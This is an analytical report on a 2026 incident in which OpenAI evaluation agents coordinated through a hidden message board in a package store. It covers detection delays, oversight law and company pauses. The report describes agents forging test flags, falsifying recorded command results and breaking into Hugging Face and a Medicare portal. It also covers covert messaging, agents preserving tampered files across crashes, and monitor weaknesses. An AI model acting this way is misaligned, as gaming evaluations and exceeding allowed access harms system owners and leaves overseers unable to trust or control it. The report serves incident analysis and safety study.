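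Some of the help is hard to explain if each agent wanted only its own pass. In the board's first hours, an agent with a solvable task completed it as intended, then told the others that its genuine flag matched the one they had learned to calculate. Agents also warned newcomers that looking at calculated flags would "poison" them. When an agent that had not yet seen its flag asked about a new way to forge results, the method's developer advised it not to use its real flag yet, because its clean record was more valuable.

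The helpers were protecting other agents' scores, so the explanation that fits best is that the models had learned both to pursue passing scores and to help teammates get them. An aim of strengthening the group for its own sake would also explain these acts, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain anything in the July record.

### What it means to give up a run

The volunteers who risked or ended their own runs are the best evidence for a group objective. How good that evidence is depends on what they thought they were giving up. Let s be an agent's chance of passing if it leaves the experiment alone, and r the risk that the experiment destroys that chance. Let N be the number of other agents that would benefit, d the increase in each one's chance of passing, and w the weight the agent gives to another's pass compared with its own. Volunteering makes sense if

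w × N × d > s × r

Suppose a poisoned agent puts its own chance of passing at 5 percent and the risk that volunteering would lose it that chance at 20 percent. Volunteering then gives up 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of a pass on average. If the result would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, they gain 3 passes in total on average. The agent should volunteer if w, the weight it gives another agent's pass relative to its own, is above 0.01 ÷ 3, or about one three-hundredth. Volunteering therefore shows that the agent gives others some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

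Agent 49903 withdrew from its experiment. By its own estimates, it stood to lose at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of a pass by continuing, 18 times as much as the poisoned agent in the example. With the same benefit to others, it would have needed a w of at least 0.06 to go ahead. An agent that valued every pass equally would have gone ahead if it expected the others to gain a fifth of a pass in total. Agent 49903 may have thought the experiment would teach them almost nothing, so its withdrawal doesn't disprove a group objective. But a small, steady regard for others is enough to explain both decisions.

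A volunteer that still had a very large budget is harder to explain this way, because it had time to look for a remedy and worried about giving up its chance. It agreed after other agents told it to sacrifice its run, so obedience may have mattered more than concern for the group. But obedience can't explain every case, because the first agents to leave programs watching the scorer were responding to a suggestion, before the board's coordinator had assigned anyone to recruit volunteers. One of them decided, "Still add," even though it had written that the information would be no use to it.

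If an agent ends its run, that is evidence that it didn't want to keep the run going. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would protect its weights, which remain after a run ends and can be used to start thousands more. Two agents planned for their project to continue if either of them crashed. Each monitored a tampered file in the shared store and promised to restore it if it disappeared. This resembles Bostrom's idea that software agents might put their goals before their own survival, but the goal here was to get past a scorer.

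### The four questions applied to July

The prompt told the agents to pass the test, and training had probably made them unusually persistent about it. Their belief in a strict scorer came from the paper describing the test and then spread through the board. Their readiness to help most likely came from the weights and was triggered by the board. Showing that the agents had developed an aim of their own would require finding one that neither the prompt nor the training explains. Nobody has found one, but the outside investigators were not asked to examine the training.

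*Did it outlast the task or run?* The board's founder passed findings to the later coordinator, but this case is uncertain because both agents were still running and had the same assigned task. A clearer case came on 19 July, when, by Cotra's account of OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old board and managed to load modified target programs into the shared store's cache. The first group had worked on a similar swap for days but never got the system to use its modified programs. Cotra guesses that the second group took the idea from the board.

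If she is right, the project outlived the runs in which it began, so it meets the definition of a persistent objective. It persisted as a method recorded in the file, and a new agent's reason to use that method would normally come from its own task. An agent with a similar test would already have a reason to continue the project, but one with unrelated work would not, unless it treated what it read as an instruction.

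The record gives no sign that the agents had goals about their own survival, values or successor models, although the investigators did not search specifically for a survival motive. The agents' goals did partly concern resources. About two-thirds of the sampled agents that joined the attack wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and one reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that general capabilities could be useful to its "peer community." Some agents also backed up their notes on the board so that a machine reset would not erase them. As far as anyone can tell, these were instrumental goals, like the household agent's request for access to the family calendar.

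*Did the agents sacrifice any of the assigned objective to pursue it?* OpenAI had assigned the agents to break in through one particular flaw. Most of those on the board gave that up early to get a passing score, and wanting to pass is enough to explain this. The volunteers also gave up some of their own chance of passing, so for them the answer is yes, though many believed they were giving up almost none. Another agent considered whether a peer's success would improve its own score. It decided that helping would be altruistic and that it had plenty of budget to spare.

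We would learn the most from an agent's last few minutes, when it has to choose between securing its own pass and helping the group once more. We know little about those choices, because something external most likely ended the main coordinators' runs, and Wijk and colleagues did not closely study what the remaining agents submitted.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could recreate the July conditions on a sealed network, with impossible tasks and a shared store, and change one thing at a time. In the table, "group objective" means an aim to strengthen the group that continues when there is no test.

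| Change | If agents want only their own score | If they have learned teamwork | If they hold a group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that nobody will score the work | They lose interest in the scorer and the board | They still answer requests | They keep gathering access for the group |
| Give newcomers an unrelated task that they can solve | They ignore the board | They help when asked, then return to their task | They neglect their task to continue the board's projects |
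| Pass every agent and end the test, but leave the board open | They stop | They finish what others have asked for | They start new projects and recruit |
| Offer a way to copy their weights that is useless for the test | They ignore it | They use it only if asked | They use it unasked |

Leaving the board open after the test is probably the most informative change. In July, almost everything the agents did could have been a step toward passing, so motives that would normally lead to different actions led to the same ones. If the agents kept working on the board after they had passed, with budget left, that work would need another explanation. The offer to copy weights is closest to the ambition Christiano found missing.

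Researchers should test sacrifice separately by telling agents their true chance of passing and asking them to risk it. If agents stop volunteering once that chance rises above 10 percent, they give little weight to others. If many still volunteer at 90 percent, they can't be doing so because they expect to fail. Some of the requests should come from a human colleague or an automated notice instead of another agent. If agents volunteer equally often no matter who asks, that would point to general helpfulness or obedience, much as researchers found in the peer-preservation replication when they replaced the AI peer with a human employee.

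Changing the training would show where the disposition came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behavior in similar situations. For more thorough investigations, METR recommends removing parts of the training data to see what effect they had. If a model trained without the collaborative tasks still tried to cheat the scorer but no longer helped others cheat, learned teamwork would better explain the help.

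Such experiments would need many separate boards, because agents on the same board read and copy each other. The choices of a hundred agents on one board are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. Even if a behavior appeared on none of 20 boards, it could still occur on up to about 14 percent of all boards, at 95 percent confidence.

The result may also depend on the model. An internal OpenAI model, since deactivated, ran most of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Unless OpenAI restores the internal model, researchers would have to use Sol. Even if Sol's agents stopped as soon as they had passed, the internal model, which was more persistent, might still have continued.

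## How long people took to notice, understand and stop the July 2026 agents

To stop the July agents, people had to notice the activity, understand it, decide what to do and act. They didn't need to know what the agents wanted. OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the activity in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July and on 19 July, but only the last attempt ended it. The agents' speed explains little of the delay.

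### The dates

OpenAI gives dates for most of these events in its technical report. Wijk and colleagues give times for what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in the package store during training | Nothing yet |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access |
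| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Received an alert, investigated and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, causing an outage | Took it offline on 5 July and switched to an empty copy on 6 July |
| 7 July | Began new test runs at about 21:00 UTC | Approved the restart |
| 8 July | Opened the main message board at about 23:00 UTC | Did not notice |
| 11–12 July | Attacked Hugging Face; many stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July | No known decision to stop them |
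| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | Remained active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, contained the agents and connected them to the attack |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the internal models involved |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

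The accounts disagree on a few dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. It lists the whole early July repair under 4 July and OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July. OpenAI's written report dates the repair to 5 and 6 July and the contact to 17 July. The report is later and more detailed, so its dates are probably right.

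The date Hugging Face noticed the attack is less certain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week," which suggests Monday 13 July or the day before. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the attack began. Hugging Face therefore took between a few hours and two days to notice.

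### Two months of warnings

The agents could use the first boards without breaking into anything, because the shared login that OpenAI had given them for Artifactory, the package store, also let them leave files for each other. About two weeks after the first note, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but the board stayed in use.

According to Willison, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, 16 days after that observation. The model had access to the store and to the messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI confirms that the internal model behind most of the July attack trained while the improvised board was available. If the company had closed the board in early June, this model could not have practiced using it.

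The next warning came on 27 June, a day after agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. Responders now had the essential facts, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, perhaps because a port sweep can look like normal work in a test of hacking ability. Agents kept their access for another eight days.

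### Why the reset of 6 July failed

The agents' own traffic brought the store down late on 4 July, which led people to act. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. They took the store offline that day, kept its contents as evidence and canceled the agents' credentials.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes into the store and restricted the requests agents could send to it. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The replacement store started empty.

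These repairs were sensible for a break-in, but the message board did not depend on a break-in. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet responders had identified a board on 27 June. When OpenAI decided to restart, the information some employees had learned had not reached the people who needed it.

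The first new agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging messages by requesting web pages with invented names, which the store then cached. The reset had prevented communication for at most 20 hours of running time. The main board, where agents wrote messages as folder names, opened about six hours later. Agents could create folders with only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

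Deleting the messages and patching the flaws left all the agents connected to the same store, where they could see what the others wrote. Giving each agent its own copy of the store would have removed that connection. OpenAI could also have tested the repair before the restart by running two agents and checking whether either could see anything the other wrote. This test might have missed messages hidden in an unusual place, but it would have drawn attention to communication between agents as well as to the break-in.

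### Eleven days without an effective alarm

The main board received 1,188 messages in its first three hours, or one every nine seconds. One person reading a message every ten seconds without a break would have needed 3.3 hours to read them all, and so could almost have kept up. Over the whole period to the end of 13 July, a message or file appeared about every six seconds on average, so keeping up would have taken two people reading at the same time.

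Ten seconds is optimistic, though. The board's first message ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA." "No consumer" meant that no other part of the target program used the output of the flaw. A person would have had to look up the task before understanding this. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks.

People could have noticed that something was wrong without reading the messages. This part of the store held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and about 1.2 million of them were parts of the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and estimated that fewer than 5 percent resembled ordinary software installation. An alarm on the number of new entries per hour could have signaled the problem without anyone understanding it, much as a preset trading limit does.

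If such an alarm had gone off ten minutes after the first message, and people had taken an hour to close the store, agents would have sent about 460 messages at the average rate of the first three hours, instead of more than 70,000. Closing the store then would still have been too late to protect the test, because within an hour an agent had posted a likely method for calculating any task's flag. But the store would have been closed more than two days before the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers.

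Two batches of agents that had started at different times stopped together early on 12 July. The investigators had not seen the agents discuss a shared time when their budgets would run out, so they inferred that an outside process had probably ended the runs. Because they did not establish what that process was or whether a person had started it, the halt can't be counted as a successful intervention. It came a week before the alert that, by OpenAI's account, began its response.

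### How two companies found they were investigating the same attack

Hugging Face had better evidence of an attack than OpenAI did, but did not know whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement by the time it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

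On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual requests involving the store's accounts and permissions. Responders linked the requests to an ExploitGym test but at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. In the early hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.

Investigators later found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to share it to identify the attacker. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

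Stopping the agents took longer than stopping the test and required finding every place where a copy of the model was in use. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of internal models by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the model behind most of the attack on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

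### Where the time went

Splitting the delay into its four parts shows how different the failures were.

| Episode | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards in training, from 12 May | About 14 days | Unknown | Unknown | Board stayed in use |
| Takeover of the store, 26 June | About 1 day | Responders soon identified the test and the board | Let the test continue | 8 days after the alert, following an outage |
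| Main board, 8 July | Nearly 11 days | About 1 day to connect it to Hugging Face | Stop the test | About 1 day for the main measures; up to 10 days for the last model |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 July | Between a few hours and 2 days | Until 20 July to identify the source | Cut off access | By 13 July |

In July, detection took about 90 percent of the time between the opening of the main board and OpenAI's first containment measures. Faster analysis or a better off switch would have saved a day at most. In June, staff detected the problem quickly but responded poorly. An extra alarm would not have helped if they had responded to it with the same advice. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

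All three dated alerts fell on a weekend. The weekend may have affected the response on 27 June, when on-call staff gave the advice, but OpenAI does not attribute the delay to it.

The shared store also lengthened the delay because it turned separate tests into one incident. Responders who looked at a single agent would have seen it asking for help or using a password, but would have needed to check the store to learn why it had the password. Agents in one test could also use access that agents in another had gained, so ending one test would not necessarily have ended the problem.

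### What the agents' speed does explain

Some actions were too fast for any person to review. The agent that gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal left an overseer the same 40 seconds to notice the message, understand it, decide and intervene. At ten seconds a message, reading just four messages would use up all of that time. The only practical way for a person to control such a step is to make the system wait for approval, which slows the agents down.

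The attack on Hugging Face took longer. Agents first got a server to release private files at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, but they did not run their own commands there until about 16:00. A team that received an alert in the morning and responded within an hour or two could have acted before this more serious stage. The agents, whose control program checked for new commands every five seconds, then went from a single machine to administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

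Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's technical timeline, beginning on 9 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says they took place over four and a half days, or about 160 actions an hour. A person reading each one for ten seconds would need about 49 hours. A team that knew where to look could manage that, but on 11 July the relevant actions were scattered among everything else happening on Hugging Face's machines.

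The agents acted too fast for people to approve each action, but their speed doesn't explain why 11 days passed before OpenAI intervened.

### How long it would take to read the record

Understanding the incident in detail was much harder than finding grounds to stop it. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take

70,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 194 hours

or nearly five 40-hour weeks. The agents' transcripts are far longer. If they averaged two million tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

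2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 100 hours

for one transcript. All 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. A team of 65 would need a year, and its members would then have to explain to each other what they had read.

Reading in order would not be enough either, because to understand a message, the investigators often had to find the agent that wrote it and the agents that acted on it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. For most of the investigation, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the board's main coordinator.

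### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

A language model can process the same record in minutes. By the investigators' last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 2.6 billion tokens take six and a half minutes. The investigators ran 12 searches across the transcripts, each for a different kind of behavior. They estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

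They worked on OpenAI's premises with confidential records, which probably explains why they used GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had taken part in the attack. Sol's filters against hacking interfered with their work at first, so OpenAI gave them a version without those filters.

Wijk and colleagues describe their analysis agents as "often-unreliable." One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that the agents under investigation had been falsifying the recorded results of their commands. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say a similar investigation in the time available would have been impossible without AI.

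The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but checking a model's findings mainly catches false claims, not events the model failed to report. To estimate how much the model missed, people have to read material it didn't flag, and reading even 1 percent of the transcripts in full would take 1,300 hours. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of summaries, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page.

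Wijk and colleagues point out that Sol might have become more likely to mislead them after reading about agents colluding. Repeating the searches with an unrelated model from another developer would reduce this risk, although that model might share some of Sol's blind spots. Investigators could also insert invented misconduct into some transcripts and measure how much of it each model finds.

Missing data was at least as serious a problem as unreliable analysis. The investigation was supposed to last two days. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, and checks by OpenAI suggested that these covered only about 25 to 30 percent of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, with some overlap. With these, the analysis agents could trace 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and they found a likely author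 for six of the other seven. People did not have a nearly complete record until mid-August, about four weeks after OpenAI contained the agents.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's report on the incident is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91. Most people's understanding of the incident will come from these reports, and much of the investigators' report is based on material that Sol highlighted.

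Hugging Face says it also used AI for most of the work of detecting and analyzing the attack. According to Tom's Hardware, it had help from a Chinese model with publicly available weights. That model, at least, came from a different company than the agents that had broken in.

### Whether ordinary isolation would have been enough

A skeptic could say that none of this required new ideas about overseeing AI. OpenAI connected thousands of agents trained in hacking to one server, gave them a shared password and restarted the test after they had taken over the server. The security company Elastic calls the attack's path through Hugging Face "familiar" and says its existing detection rules watch for such behavior. Elastic sells those rules, and even if they match the attack in hindsight, people might have missed the alerts among others at the time. Still, the techniques Elastic lists, such as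 stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next, are well known.

The objection is largely right about the message board. Separate stores would have stopped agents from communicating this way, regardless of what they wanted or how fast they worked. OpenAI imposed much stricter isolation on 20 July, when it removed Artifactory from the agents' environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It could have done so in June, though this would have interrupted tests that needed software or the internet.

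It is less convincing about the agents' route to the internet. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, but they found at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between 26 June and 13 July. Isolation depends on software that may contain more flaws, and agents that have days to work can keep looking for them. Using several barriers helps only if breaking one doesn't make the next easier to break, but in July the same server was the agents' package store, meeting place and way out.

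OpenAI later found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands before an agent runs them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company tested. OpenAI was not using the reviewer during the evaluation. The reviewer can respond within seconds, which a human can't do for thousands of agents, but people would then need a way to find what it missed.

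OpenAI would also have had to provide better isolation, because Hugging Face did not run the agents and could not separate them, inspect their messages or end their test. Hugging Face could only detect what the agents did on its own machines and shut them out.

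## Who can change an agent's objectives, tools and access: laws and company commitments

Different people may control an agent's objectives, its tools and its access. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access to its servers but could not change their instructions. The person who has control may also fail to notice a change or be unable to undo it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that a badly designed or governed AI system can open new paths for attackers through excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. Untrusted inputs can change an agent's objectives because the agent can pick up a new aim from text it reads.

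| What changes | Who can change it | What a person can read | How fast someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective in the context | The operator, or anyone whose text the agent reads and follows | Prompts, messages and saved notes | By the next run, unless a copy survives in a file |
| Objective in the weights | The developer, through training | Test results, but no list of goals | Slowly by retraining, faster by returning to an older version |
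| Tools | The operator, or the agent itself if it can write and run code | Settings and logs of commands | At once for an official tool; later for programs the agent wrote |
| Access | The owner of a system, or anyone with a working password | Records of logins and permissions | Within minutes for a known password; stolen data stays stolen |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a conflict over objectives. OpenAI had told a model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to submit results on a public website. The model got around restrictions on outside access and submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from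 Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. Closing the submission therefore could not undo its influence on another developer's agent.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal description of human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

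- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate," and the measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify what the organization using it (the deployer) has to do. Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping the system.

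Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that books a plumber is not normally high-risk. The Act also generally leaves out research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's July evaluation even if it had taken place in Europe.

The EU has postponed these duties as well. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

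The warning about automation bias addresses a real weakness in human review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. People trust accurate systems more, so a more capable system can be harder to supervise. If a system makes one serious error in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer reads 200 a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every five days and can easily start to read less carefully in between.

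The post argues that Article 14 doesn't seriously address this problem. The current text names automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it won't necessarily keep them attentive. One person quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea." A provider could test reviewers by inserting known errors into the work they review and counting how many they catch.

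Reviewers also need records of what an agent did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 applies alongside other requirements, including record keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. Without a record of when an agent gained a password or read an instruction, an overseer could stop the agent but might not know what to reverse.

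### Testing Article 14 on a group of agents

Suppose an employer uses three agents to recruit staff. The first summarizes applications, the second ranks them and the third invites people to interviews. The first writes in a shared file that applicants with career gaps rarely accept offers, and the second begins to rank those applicants lower.

A person reading the rankings may find each one plausible. To understand the change, they need to see the shared file and know when the ranking agent read it. They can override a ranking they suspect, but if 200 applications arrive each day and nobody finds the note for ten working days, they have 2,000 rankings to reconsider. The stop button would halt all three agents but leave the note where the next run could read it, and applicants who should have been invited would still have no invitation.

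For this group, a "safe state" would have to include the shared file and any unfinished work. Stopping the third agent after it canceled an interview but before it arranged another could leave an applicant without one. The provider would need to specify who handles such cases and how to remove a bad instruction before restarting.

An essayist in Social Europe objects more broadly that, for the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act relies heavily on evaluating and testing each model, even though a group of agents can behave in ways that no model does alone. The essayist compares this to judging a financial system by inspecting one bank. The naming-game experiments support the objection, because groups of models developed preferences that individual models did not have.

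The objection is weaker against Article 14, which applies to a *system*. A system can contain several agents, so a company that sells the three recruiting agents as one product has to make sure people can oversee the whole product. But if an applicant's agent, made by another company, negotiates with the recruiting agents, each provider could make its own system easy to supervise while nobody supervises the exchange between the two systems. People whose agents used Moltbook had a similar problem, because they could inspect their agents' files but did not control the forum's instructions.

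The essayist also argues that liability law relies on tracing a harm to an action and the action to an actor, and that thousands of interactions between agents can obscure those links. This may become a serious problem when many companies' agents work together. But the argument doesn't fit the July attack very well, because OpenAI trained the models, launched the agents and ran the network they shared. Investigators struggled to reconstruct which agent did what, but they didn't need to know that to identify the company responsible.

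### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

The European duties do not apply yet, and so far AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to stop their agents. OpenAI's benchmark example came from limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods. The company paused access after finding unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed. Many of its safeguards checked actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved.

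OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained them to remember better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

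These results are encouraging, but OpenAI itself chose the cases and graded the misses. It published the results on 20 July, the same day it contained the agents that had taken over one of its research clusters. The monitoring could not affect agents in tests where OpenAI had not switched it on.

In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to more of its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule shortens the time to decide because it sets in advance what happens when staff remain unsure. The on-call staff had no such rule in June.

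The two half hours add up to one hour. At the July message board's opening pace, agents would have sent about 400 messages in that time. But the hour begins only when the monitor flags a concern, and OpenAI went nearly 11 days in July without an effective alarm about the main board. A very sensitive monitor would take up staff time with false alerts. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of 10,000 sessions a day, clearing those 50 alerts at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours a day.

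OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). When it announced the pause, OpenAI said its standards had to stay ahead of the risks of testing more capable models internally. The security work was expensive, and the monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

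### The September pause and what followed

Less than a month later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused training of its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

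OpenAI used agents to test its repairs, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some of these flaws let agents leave their restricted environments, reach the internet or communicate with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

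The public learned of this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had therefore decided both when the danger justified a pause and when it was safe to resume, and outsiders learned of the decision to resume three weeks after it was made.

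OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which could make such decisions easier to check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the July evaluation might have claimed that no agent could read another's messages, and a trial with two agents could have disproved that claim. The value of a safety case depends on whether someone outside the company can inspect the evidence and reject the argument.

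Companies can also decide not to release a model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps the model away from customers and their data, but it doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company, where the July agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face.

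Anthropic has taken similar steps. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

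Embedded evaluators could help outsiders learn of failures sooner. The pilot review gives some reason to think they would also find problems the company missed. But an evaluator who can only report a weakness still depends on the company to fix it. The company would have to agree before a costly training run begins which findings require a pause and who can approve a restart, because the pressure to continue will be greatest once the run is under way.

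### The breach of the Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how long it can take for information about an agent's actions to reach the people accountable for the system it entered. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards a question about public medical spending. When a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, rejected some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way into the site. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

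Most of the delay can be measured from correspondence that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the following dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The breach happened on 19 June in that time zone, when it was still 18 June in universal time.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
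| Documentation until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email until agency staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | From 10 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so nobody was watching for it when it happened. The company then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but several of the government's main cyber and AI safety offices only heard about the incident days later.

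Government systems had also failed to detect the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to examine the government's failure too. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within one day of discovering them could have brought OpenAI's report forward by about four weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

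Early accounts of the incident were also incomplete. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other websites appeared to be entirely normal. The timeline based on the November documents indicates that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempt was not necessarily harmful, but it is part of how the agent behaved when it met an obstacle.

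At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and called the company's response "not good enough." Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon promised to give notice immediately in future and said it was better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI was also reviewing tests dating back to November 2025.

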